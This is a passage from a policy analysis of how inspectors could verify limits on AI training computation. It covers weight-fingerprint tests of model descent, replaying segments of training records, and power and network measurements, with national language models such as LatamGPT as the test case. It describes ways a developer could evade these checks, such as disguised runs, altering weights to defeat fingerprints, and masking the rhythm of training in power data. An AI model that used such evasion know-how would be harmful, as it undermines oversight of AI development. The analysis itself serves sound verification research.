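| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 700 billion | 250 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | 700 billion | 183 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 trillion | 178 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 135 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With thresholds that allowed at most 1 percent false matches, AWM detected all ten models, HuRef five and REEF two. Of the study's 60 related pairs, including fine-tuned, enlarged and pruned models, AWM detected all, HuRef 52 and REEF 18. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-Coder scored about 38 out of 100 on AWM's original scale, compared with 97 for the Korean adaptation. Its score was still 25 times the highest score for an unrelated pair.

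Most national projects fall well within the range tested. AWM easily recognised a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had been trained on 620 billion further tokens, about twice as many as LatamGPT's developers used. But Colosseum is much larger than any model in the test, and Moonshot's run of 15 trillion tokens was longer than any tested.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the Intrinsic method, alleges that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, based on a correlation of 0.927. It then cites the signal's survival through Huawei's claimed 15 trillion tokens of training as evidence that the method is robust. This is circular, because the survival is evidence of robustness only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which the method was supposed to establish. Chen and colleagues also found that the method's scores for unrelated models overlap with its scores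 for different-sized models from the same series.

### Where the tests can fail

AWM made no errors in its authors' test, but the test was small. It detected all ten descendants that had undergone heavy training. If those ten detections were independent trials, AWM could still miss up to 26 percent of such descendants, at the 95 percent confidence level. It made no false matches in 90 pairs, so the true false-match rate could be as high as about 3 percent. That limit is somewhat optimistic because the 90 pairs came from just 20 models. Inspectors could narrow both ranges at little expense by running the method on many more published models whose history they know.

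Methods that compare weights position by position are harder to apply when the architecture has changed. Zhu and colleagues' exact test needs both models to have the same architecture. AWM can pair up layers when the models have different numbers of them. It identified all ten models that developers had enlarged into mixtures of experts and all ten pruned models, from which developers had removed parts. However, the score for one pruned model, a 1-billion-parameter model cut down from Llama 3 8B, works out at only about 4 out of 100. AWM also relies on inherited embeddings. If a national project replaced both the tokenizer and the embeddings, the method would have nothing to match in its first step, and inspectors would need a test that uses only the inner layers.

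A developer can also merge models by averaging their weights. The merged model has several parents, so a match with one doesn't rule out the others. Chen and colleagues' correlation across layers still detected the shared base after merging. He and colleagues have yet to test their method on merged models.

Comparing weights and comparing outputs can give opposite results for a distilled model. If a developer trains a network from random weights to imitate Llama, Zhu and colleagues deliberately count the two models as independent because they share no weights. That is correct under an agreement that defines adaptation by its starting weights. A test based on outputs might still link the models, because Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that recognisable traces in a model's writing persist in distilled versions.

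Research on deliberately altering models has mostly studied how to hide descent. He et al. changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to disrupt their own fingerprint. They reduced the model's similarity to its base from almost 1 to 0.89, just under the threshold in their larger test, while raising its perplexity by only 3 percent. Reducing the similarity to 0.65 raised perplexity by 12 percent. Inspectors checking a declared adaptation would also need tests that researchers have tried to trick into reporting descent where there is none.

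### What a positive result proves

A convincing match shows that the model's weights started from the declared base or a close relative, but not which one. If a government declared Llama 3.1 but had started from somebody else's heavily trained descendant of Llama 3.1, a comparison with Llama 3.1 would still give a match. Inspectors could look for a closer match among published descendants, but they could not check against an unpublished intermediate model.

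A match also does not put an upper limit on how much training followed. AWM recognises Qwen2.5-Coder as a descendant of Qwen2.5 7B, even though training it on 5.5 trillion further tokens took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what the draft treaty would allow for training an existing model. The more training a test can withstand, the less a match reveals about how much took place. A disguised new run that really started from the declared base would therefore pass the test, as long as the trace of descent survived.

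No published method appears to estimate the number of added tokens, or the computation, from the weights alone. Chen and colleagues come closest. For each weight matrix, they take the 256 directions in which it stretches its input most and measure how far these have rotated from those of the base model. The resulting score emphasizes the directions and layers that changed most, and is 1 if nothing has rotated. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on growing portions of one instruction dataset, the score fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.935 with a quarter, 0.903 with half and 0.889 with all of it.

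An inspector could not turn such a score into a token count, because other training choices also affect it. Chen and colleagues also trained one base model on the same data using three methods, and each rotated different parts of the network by different amounts. AWM's scores have the same limitation. Llemma and Qwen2-Math were each trained on 700 billion further tokens, yet their implied scores are about 71 and 52, and Qwen2.5-Math scored about 50 after 1 trillion. In the Basque experiments described earlier, leaving out English text moved the weights 15 times as far in the same number of steps.

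The distance between two sets of weights could in principle give a minimum amount of training, because common training algorithms move each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in a single step. But this minimum would be low. At the Estonian project's peak learning rate of 0.00005, a thousand steps could move a weight by 0.05, which is more than the size of most weights in such a model. An agreement would also need a maximum, which the distance cannot provide, because a much longer run could produce the same distance by taking smaller steps or moving weights back and forth. Inspectors would have to establish the maximum from evidence about the run itself, such as training records.

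## Checking how much training was done

A disguised new run is training that is declared as an adaptation but is really a much larger run or a different model. It can take three forms at a declared site.

| Form | What the developer misstates | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understated run: a real continuation of the declared base, but far longer than declared | The amount of training | Chip time, training records |
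| False adaptation: a new or greatly enlarged network presented as a continuation | Where the weights came from | First checkpoint, starting loss, descent tests |
| Cover run: an honest adaptation, with other training hidden on the same chips | What else the site did | Unexplained chip time, power and network measurements |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared work is what its developer says it is from checking that a site does no undeclared work. Even a perfect record of an adaptation doesn't show whether there was a second run at the same site. The paper's methods are meant for operations that use thousands of chips for several months. SEA-LION's developers never used more than 128 chips at once, so inspectors of national projects would have to check much smaller operations.

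### What the chips could have done

The number of chips and how long they ran limit how much training could have been done. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips perform about 5.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

| Computation (FLOP) | Time on 128 H200s | H200s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 × 10²³ (LatamGPT) | 29 days | 41 |
| 10²⁴ | 228 days | 325 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.3 years | 3,250 |
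| 10²⁶ | 63 years | 32,500 |

A government that had 128 such chips and ran them for a month can't have trained anything like Apertus, which would have taken those chips almost four years.

To set a firm upper limit on the amount of training, inspectors should assume perfect utilisation, since a developer might be more efficient than expected. Running at their peak rate for 29 days, the 128 chips would perform 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 2.5 times what LatamGPT's developers needed. In 8-bit arithmetic they could perform twice as many, about 6.3 × 10²³. The inspectors could therefore be certain that the run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could not rule out that it was about five times as large as declared.

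Inspectors also need to measure total computing capacity instead of counting chips. One of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips has about two and a half times the capacity of an H200, so a single rack of 72 would outperform the 128-chip cluster.

The bound depends on reliable evidence of how long the chips ran, since a developer could begin training before the declared start or continue after the declared end. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the servers' power supply, protected by tamper-evident seals and cameras. Training keeps chips near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so the length of a run should be easy to measure this way. The meters would have to be inside the building, because 128 H200s draw about 90 kilowatts, which would hardly be noticeable in a large data centre's electricity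 supply. By comparison, the same review puts one rack of Nvidia's newest system at 190 to 230 kilowatts.

Once inspectors know how many chip-hours a site used, they can compare them with what the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, because assuming a low one would let a developer hide extra work. But a high assumption can make an honest team look suspicious. At 40 percent utilisation, SEA-LION's 8.4 × 10²² FLOP would have taken about 59,000 chip-hours, but the team used 76,160. The remaining 17,000 would be enough for another 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice what the draft treaty would let anyone do without approval. The team needed the extra hours because its chips ran at about 31 percent of their peak.

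Baker and colleagues put chip utilisation anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have organised it. Teams that are still learning to train large models will tend to leave the largest unexplained gaps, and learning to do this was a main aim in Singapore. Baker and colleagues suggest offering technical help to operators who can't run their chips efficiently.

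### Following a run through its records

Inspectors can narrow the remaining range by checking the training records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out how this might work between states. The starting weights, training settings and sequence of data almost exactly determine a model's final weights. An inspector with all three could repeat the run and compare the results, but this would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore proposed repeating only selected segments, an idea taken from proof of learning, a method developers can use to prove that they own a model.

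Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the proposal into a procedure and tested it. With some later refinements, an inspection of a continued-pretraining run would have five steps:

1. The developer declares the base model, code, settings and data, and fixes the order in which the model will read the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the file changes.
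3. The inspectors choose segments of the run at random.
4. For each chosen segment, they load the checkpoint at its start, train on the declared data, and compare the resulting weights with the checkpoint at its end.
5. They confirm that the first checkpoint matches the public base model and that the last one matches the model the developer handed over.

The order of the data matters because a developer could otherwise select or arrange texts so that training steers the weights towards a model produced in some other way. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the order from the data. They hash every text, d₁ to d_a, and hash the results again, together with a random number r that the developer picks:

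s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

The number s then determines how a standard program shuffles the texts. If the developer changes one character in one text, the whole order changes, so a second dataset that leads to the same final weights would be extremely hard to find.

In *SciCheck* (2026), the inspectors draw the segments using a random number generated only after the developer has submitted the hashes, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that will be checked. After each draw, the developer can delete the segments that weren't chosen, which saves a lot of storage. A checkpoint for resuming a 70-billion-parameter run takes up roughly 840 gigabytes, because it includes running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. If SEA-LION's developers had saved one every 500 steps, they would have accumulated about 80 terabytes.

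The fifth step, which follows *OVIG* (2026), is to check that the sequence of checkpoints begins with the declared starting model and ends with the delivered model. This is easier for continued pretraining than for training from scratch, because anyone can download a starting model such as Llama and compare it with the first checkpoint bit by bit. A developer training from scratch might choose supposedly random starting weights to suit a false record, and statistical tests of randomness are too loose to prevent this.

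### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments in a record are false and inspectors repeat k of them, the probability that they draw at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If half the segments are false, five random draws give inspectors a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If a tenth are false, they need 29 draws for a 95 percent chance. SEA-LION's run is divided into 96 segments, so 29 draws would mean repeating 30 percent of the training. If the developers had saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, 29 draws would mean repeating only 3 percent, but there would be ten times as many checkpoints to store.

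Repeating a segment never gives exactly the same weights. Chips round every result, and thousands of them working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny differences appear and grow. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the repeated and reported end weights relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

error = ‖Ŵ − W_end‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W_start‖ + ‖W_end − W_start‖)

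Here Ŵ is the inspectors' result. If both versions moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. Inspectors set the tolerance by measuring how much several honest repetitions of the training differ. A stricter tolerance makes cheating harder but leads to more false accusations.

The inspectors need hardware that can carry out the same training, though they don't need to reproduce the run bit for bit. SEA-LION's developers switched from H200s to H100s partway through, so inspectors would need both types of GPU or would have to show that the tolerance holds across them. If inspectors can't obtain suitable hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun the chosen segment with more frequent checkpoints and that the inspectors then repeat a small part of that rerun.

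Matching weights are not quite enough, because dishonest code could load a result computed earlier instead of training. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors require the code to follow the ordinary form of training:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g₁, …, g_i)

where g₁ to g_i are the gradients (the directions that would reduce the loss) calculated so far and u is a short, simple update rule. The inspectors would calculate the gradients with a routine of their own. This leaves a developer much less code in which to hide something.

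### What the tests have caught

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test based on memorisation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

If the record is accurate, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model read d. Inspectors only have to run the model on a sample of texts. If they sample 1 percent of the data from each segment, the new tests take 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. For LatamGPT, that would be about nine hours on its 128 chips.

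The main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers simulated several kinds of fraud:

- They joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints had no memory of the texts in the earlier segments.
- They filled such a gap with artificial checkpoints halfway between the real ones. This concealed any irregularity in the loss, but the artificial checkpoints failed the memorisation test.
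- They claimed to have used data that they had left out. The memorisation test detected even small omissions.
- They trained on undeclared text in one segment, adding either 50 percent more from the same source or 5 percent more from a collection of code. The memorisation test missed this, because it can only use texts the inspectors know about, but repeating the segment revealed it.

The experiments with undeclared text are the most relevant to understated training runs. Inspectors need to repeat training to find extra data, and the low-compute test can't replace this. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. That gap is serious for a copyright dispute or a search for a planted backdoor, but it matters less for a limit on total computation. If SEA-LION's developers had secretly doubled the data in 5 of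 96 segments, they would have added only about 5 percent to the run.

A false claim of adaptation would most resemble the joined runs. The developer would have to show inspectors the real Llama at the start and a different model at the end, so the recorded weights would have to change from one to the other at some point. If the final model was trained separately, it should also fail a descent test.

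All this evidence comes from small models. Choi and colleagues found the memorisation effect in published models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. It could also be weak in continued pretraining, because teams often keep the rate low throughout and the base model may already have seen the replayed English text. The procedure also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material, so nobody can fix the data in advance. Inspectors would need other evidence for that stage.

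Record checks can only show whether the developer's account is true of the model it handed over. If a team trained a model on 300 billion tokens, delivered it with an accurate record, and then continued training a private copy for another year, every segment in the record would pass. Inspectors would have to detect the extra year of training from the site's chip-hours.

The arrangements for such checks mostly don't exist yet. Re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order". It expects most of the mechanisms it reviews to need years of research and development, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The draft treaty relies heavily on such access, since inspectors would see the code and data before approving a run.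 In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described the research as early-stage and said that he and others were "not totally sure what to do".

Most national language projects publish their weights anyway, so letting inspectors hold copies is less risky for them than for a company like OpenAI. The training data may be more sensitive than the weights, especially if a ministry contributed government records that it wanted to keep out of foreign hands.

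### Signs of a genuine continuation

Training that really continues from a pretrained model starts at a low loss. In the Basque experiments, Llama 2 7B started at a loss of about 3.2, while a network with random weights would have started at about 10.4. As the learning rate warms up, the loss usually rises briefly and then falls again, most visibly on text like the base model's original training data. If a team raises the learning rate gently, the loss may hardly rise at all, so the lack of a rise is poor evidence of fraud.

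The first checkpoint is better evidence than a loss curve, which a developer can invent. If the team kept the base model's architecture and vocabulary, the first checkpoint should be identical to the published file. If the team added tokens or layers, inspectors can run the script that made the changes and check that it turns the public model into the first checkpoint. The German, English and Bavarian model, which has extra layers, would pass this second check.

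The running averages saved with each checkpoint can also help show whether training began before the declared start. Developers normally publish a model's weights without these averages, so an outside team's training algorithm starts with them at zero. If they are already nonzero in the first saved state, some training took place earlier.

The training data need not be mostly in the local language, as the Estonian and Finnish mixtures showed, so the total number of tokens is more informative than the local share. A developer that had 50 billion tokens of Finnish and used them once, as 30 percent of the mixture, would train on about 167 billion tokens in total. If the same developer declared a language adaptation of 5 trillion tokens, 99 percent of the training would be on other data, and inspectors could reasonably ask what that training was for.

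Checking that the data are what the developer says they are is a separate task. Baker and colleagues list several methods:

- comparing the frequency of different tokens with what is normal for that kind of text
- tracing a random sample to public collections or to the people who supplied it
- asking for the program that generated any synthetic text
- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, or having a capable model read it

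Some of these checks would be harder for small languages. Inspectors may have no reliable statistics for ordinary Khmer or Lao, and an existing model that predicts Burmese badly will assign low probability even to genuine Burmese text. Inspectors would probably have to rely more on tracing the text's sources and on people who can read it.

### Whether power measurements can identify continued pretraining

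Power measurements are unlikely to distinguish continued pretraining from pretraining from scratch. For a given model and batch size, the chips perform the same operations in the same order in both cases. They multiply different numbers, which slightly affects power draw, but no one has shown that this effect can be used to tell whether a run began from random or trained weights.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the weight update, when the chip briefly draws less power because it is waiting for memory. The researchers used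 17 published models, so the training they recorded was further training of existing weights. They counted both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters as training and had no separate category for pretraining.

A slower meter on the whole facility can detect the rhythm of training, in which many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, the method found at least 96 percent of training runs against a background of ordinary model use, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. When simulated operators tried to hide the rhythm, the most effective approach hid up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the two most effective variations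 required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss.

In the simulation, fine-tuning had a slower rhythm than pretraining, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second instead of 0.5 to 1.5. Rhythm is not a reliable way to tell them apart, however, because it depends on model size, batch size and hardware. A team that continued pretraining with the original model's batch size on a similar cluster would produce much the same rhythm as the original run.

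A small cluster may fall outside both ranges. SEA-LION's 47,684 steps took 695 hours, or about 52 seconds each. Inspectors would have to search for much slower rhythms than the simulation covered, or for shorter cycles within each step.

Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. This is a sensible start where training is rare, but at a site with permission to adapt a model, detecting training would only confirm what the developer had already declared.

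Power measurements are more useful for the hours in which the developer has declared no training. A government might, for example, declare a 29-day run and then use the same chips to serve the finished model to the public. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that would suit this situation. The method learns the pattern of supply current that the declared work produces on a particular chip and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

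The check depends on a recording of the declared work that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added training to 18 of the 358 five-second windows used to set the alarm threshold, the method stopped detecting the best-hidden training and raised no alarm to reveal the problem. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and repeat it over several days. They should also run disguised training from time to time to test the alarm. The declared work in the experiment never included training. If a project did declare a training run, a second, undeclared run with similar software and a similar model would presumably look much like it.

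### Looking for a second run

Finding a cover run while the declared training is still going on therefore depends on measuring how much computation is being done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work would be consistent with a given energy reading. Hidden work is hard to rule out because the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation uses between 1.1 and 2.2 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved. An operator could do the declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for something else, and the total would still look like the declared work done with more energy per operation.

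The chips' spare energy or spare capacity, whichever is smaller, limits the hidden work. In the worst case, an inspector who has a power meter and has confirmed the declared number format can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity in that format. The figure exceeds one because the hidden work may use faster 8-bit arithmetic. This worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, about what a well-run training job achieves.

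Hidden training would more likely use 16-bit arithmetic. If the A100 measurements carry over to the H200, then at LatamGPT's assumed 40 percent utilisation the meter could not rule out hidden work using all of the remaining 60 percent. Over 29 days that is up to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one and a half times the declared run. A real operator could not use all of it, because much of the unused capacity consists of brief waits for data. In a practical demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues used 22 percent of a chip's capacity for declared work and 41 percent for hidden work, while matching the energy use of a run with no hidden work.

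Inspectors could reduce the worst-case figure from 1.16 to 0.34 by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use, but only if they also knew the chips' clock speed throughout. Re-running the work barely lowers the figure without that information, and no method for observing clock speed securely is ready for use. Under the study's most favourable assumptions, the figure falls to 0.059, which would still leave room for 1.9 × 10²² FLOP in a month on LatamGPT's cluster.

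Inspectors might learn more from network traffic. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train copies of a model in parallel exchange gradients for every weight, so a larger model produces more traffic. Some common training methods also send the weights themselves between chips, and inspectors could compare a sample of these with the declared checkpoints. This would help detect both false adaptations and cover runs. But nobody has built such a system for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list how to analyze the recorded data as an open research problem.

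A cruder measure is to restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast connections within a group of chips while sharply limiting the data that can enter or leave it. Their example is a group of 128 chips, which is also the size of LatamGPT's planned cluster. A group that size could carry out a national project's training, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a much larger run. The restriction would make the limits set by chip count and time much more reliable, at least until developers get better at training over slow connections.

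## Whether an agreement should permit continued pretraining

No published proposal seems to set out a full case for letting governments continue the pretraining of open-weight models under a limit on AI training. One can reconstruct it from what supporters of national models say, as an argument with four premises:

1. A national model gets its general ability from a base model that anyone can already download.
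2. Training on local-language text adds little to that ability.
3. Inspectors can check that a government did the training it declared.
4. Governments value these models highly, and would resent or refuse an agreement that banned them.

If all four hold, an agreement that banned the training would lose members and gain little safety. LatamGPT is a good test of the first two because an outside researcher has compared it with other models, including Meta's chat version of the same Llama base.

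### What LatamGPT gained and lost

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) released LatamGPT's weights on 1 June 2026 without benchmark scores. The most complete independent evaluation is *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, in which the language-model researcher vgaraujov gave four chat models the same tests in Spanish.

CENIA built two of the tests, CHOCLO and Trueque. CHOCLO covers Latin American food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures, and Trueque uses questions collected from people in the region. For both, another AI model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The other four tests cover general academic reasoning (MMLU-ProX), school mathematics (MGSM), emotional reasoning (EQ-Bench) and medical exams (HeadQA).

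| Test | Questions | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

LatamGPT beat Llama on CHOCLO by 1.9 points, or about 2,000 questions. That lead is too large to be chance, and it held at every level of difficulty, but it is a small gain from 300 billion tokens of training. On Trueque, the lead was 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. LatamGPT lost almost 16 points on academic reasoning and 10 on school mathematics.

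vgaraujov credits the regional text for LatamGPT's lead over the newer models on CHOCLO, since Gemma and Qwen were presumably never shown such facts. But Llama without the regional text also beat both of them. It was already 6.3 points ahead of Gemma, and LatamGPT extended that to 8.2. Most of the lead probably comes from size, because a network with 70 billion parameters can store more obscure facts than one with 31 billion.

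The cause of the losses is less certain, because LatamGPT also went through fine-tuning that differed from Meta's. Separating the effects of the two stages would require testing the model from before fine-tuning, but Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page lists only the fine-tuned version. The blog attributes the losses to continued pretraining because fine-tuning normally raises such scores a little. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 79.3 to 83.6 on a similar English test. The project's own slides support this explanation, since they show a ten-point fall from forgetting. They also show trials with lower learning rates and replayed science text, so the team knew about the problem and was working on it.

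Official results have been slow to appear. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a technical report was due "soon", and TeleSemana's article at the end of October on Microsoft's support for the project included no scores. The independent figures come mostly from single runs, so the smaller differences may change.

LatamGPT fits the first two premises well. Llama could already do nearly everything LatamGPT can, and the added training didn't improve its general reasoning. The Estonian and Finnish projects fit too, since their developers used better data mixtures but mostly just preserved the base model's English abilities. But all this evidence is about training meant to teach a language, and a rule that permits a certain amount of continued pretraining also permits developers to use the same computation for other purposes.

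### What the same computation could do instead

Small amounts of continued pretraining on mathematics and code can raise a model's general abilities a lot. *PRISM* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Granite-4 Micro, on 10.5 billion tokens of such text. The model's average score rose from 26.3 to 40.2 in mathematics and from 1.3 to 9.6 in code, while two general scores fell by two or three points. The gains levelled off after roughly 15 to 27 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training on the 10.5 billion tokens took 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

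*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Steerling-8B, a model designed so that people can trace its reasoning. Its developers compared four data mixtures in runs of 10 billion tokens each. The mixture with extra code improved scores on every benchmark, while training on code alone did not improve scores as broadly. Steerling was a favourable case, because it had seen little mathematics or code before and an earlier training method had damaged some of its abilities.

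Neither experiment advanced what is publicly available, because a small model that improves at mathematics is still behind larger ones that anyone can download. Continued training of an already strong model matters more for an agreement, and the gains there are smaller but real. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained a model called N-3.5 Lightning on up to 500 billion tokens, then applied identical fine-tuning to the original and to each intermediate version. After 500 billion tokens, the model solved 3.8 percentage points more of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and 7.0 more in a multilingual version. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came within 100 billion tokens. That is a third of LatamGPT's total, so a token limit generous enough for LatamGPT would have allowed that much training.

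The second premise therefore holds for local-language text but not for continued pretraining in general. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by roughly doubling the training tokens of an already strong model, which shows how far continued pretraining can go without a limit.

The choice of base model matters even more. Gemma 4 has fewer than half as many parameters as LatamGPT but scored 37 points higher on academic reasoning, even with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. In a companion post, vgaraujov writes that when you adapt a base model "you inherit its ceiling." A team starting today could train Gemma 4 on LatamGPT's whole corpus of 297 billion tokens using about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of what the LatamGPT project used, and would begin from a much better model.

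This supports permission in one respect, because Gemma's abilities are already public and the team would not have created them. It also means that developers can build a more capable model with the same computation allowance each time a stronger base model appears. An agreement could prevent this by also limiting new base models, as the MIRI draft does.

The first premise has exceptions. CNAS reports that the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, reportedly on a proprietary base. In such a case, the government may be adding to abilities the public doesn't have, and inspectors have no published file to compare with the first checkpoint. A permission that rests on the first premise should cover only bases whose weights were public before a fixed date.

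### Checking the work, and why governments want it

Inspectors with access to the site could establish most of what the third premise requires. They could compare the first checkpoint with the published base, use chip-hours to calculate an upper bound on computation, and rerun random segments of the training. They would have much more trouble confirming that the training was meant to improve the model in a particular language. The data mixtures in genuine Finnish and Estonian projects were 70 to 80 percent English, code, mathematics and similar material, the same sort of text that raised the scores in *PRISM*. So inspectors can enforce a limit on the amount of training, but a rule about its purpose would lead to disputes over data mixtures.

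Politicians talk as though the fourth premise were true. When Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, launched LatamGPT in February 2026, he said that the region was defending "our identity and our right to exist" (Rivero, 2026, *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*). The funding is more modest than the rhetoric. Rivero reports about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from a regional development bank, plus $10 million that a Chilean university invested in a supercomputing centre.

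Rivero thinks the project's real value lies in training people and building research networks across 15 countries, and doubts that the model can keep an advantage over large companies that could adapt their own products cheaply. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, similarly compares Latin American researchers who have no large model to work on with people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. A ban on large training runs would do the most harm to the project's goal of building expertise, because access to somebody else's finished model doesn't give engineers practice in training one.

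For other purposes, governments have options that need less training. Brookings suggests adapters for each country's slang or tax forms, which would take days to train instead of months. vgaraujov suggests retrieval, in which a model looks things up in regional texts when it answers. That would suit questions about Peruvian festivals, and every new model could use the same texts. Retrieval would do less for a model that writes clumsy Khmer, and in the Basque experiments adapters trained on raw text taught the model little. So speakers of small languages have the strongest case for continued pretraining. They also have the least text, so their projects need the least computation.

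### The argument for a tight limit

People who favour a tight limit argue that nobody knows at what point training becomes dangerous. In its post on thresholds, MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the right decision is to brake hard. Developers can predict how a model's loss will fall as they add computation, but they cannot use loss to predict when a model could, for example, do AI research by itself. Predictions of loss also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly.

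MIRI describes its own thresholds as gambles. Governments that adopted them would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods that existed when the agreement began, and that 10²² FLOP isn't enough even for someone who has secretly developed better methods. Both thresholds are low by current standards. MIRI estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars. It wants the limits below today's leading models as a precaution, because those models may already be close to some dangerous abilities.

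Any fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as methods improve. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster fall. Even at the slower rate, 10²³ FLOP would achieve after two years what took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP at the start.

A supporter of tight limits could also object to language exemptions, which MIRI's post does not discuss. If governments may train for longer whenever they say the purpose is linguistic, a developer who wants to improve a model's programming ability will declare a language project and describe the code as replay data. The *PRISM* result supports this objection, since about 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code were enough for a large gain.

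Not knowing which scale of training is dangerous is a good reason for caution, but it could justify ever lower limits, since even 10²¹ FLOP might be too much. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks that 10²⁰ FLOP could suffice for superintelligence and concludes that the plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low, because nobody could enforce it. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP as its lower threshold partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, and it says that limits set too low would waste a great deal of value. MIRI is therefore already weighing benefits against an unknown risk, and the benefits of a Latin American language model should be counted too.

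The argument from improving methods applies mainly to runs that happen before an agreement starts or that nobody monitors. The draft would permit only approved methods in monitored runs. If inspectors can enforce that rule, a monitored language project in 2029 would not get much more out of its computation than one in 2027. Failure to enforce it would be a more serious problem for the agreement than language projects are.

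The objection about sheltering general training is the hardest to answer, because honest projects do need replay. It counts against any exemption that a government can claim just by naming a purpose. If inspectors have seen the data, it is a much weaker objection to a run like LatamGPT, which added 2 percent to the computation used to train a 2024 model.

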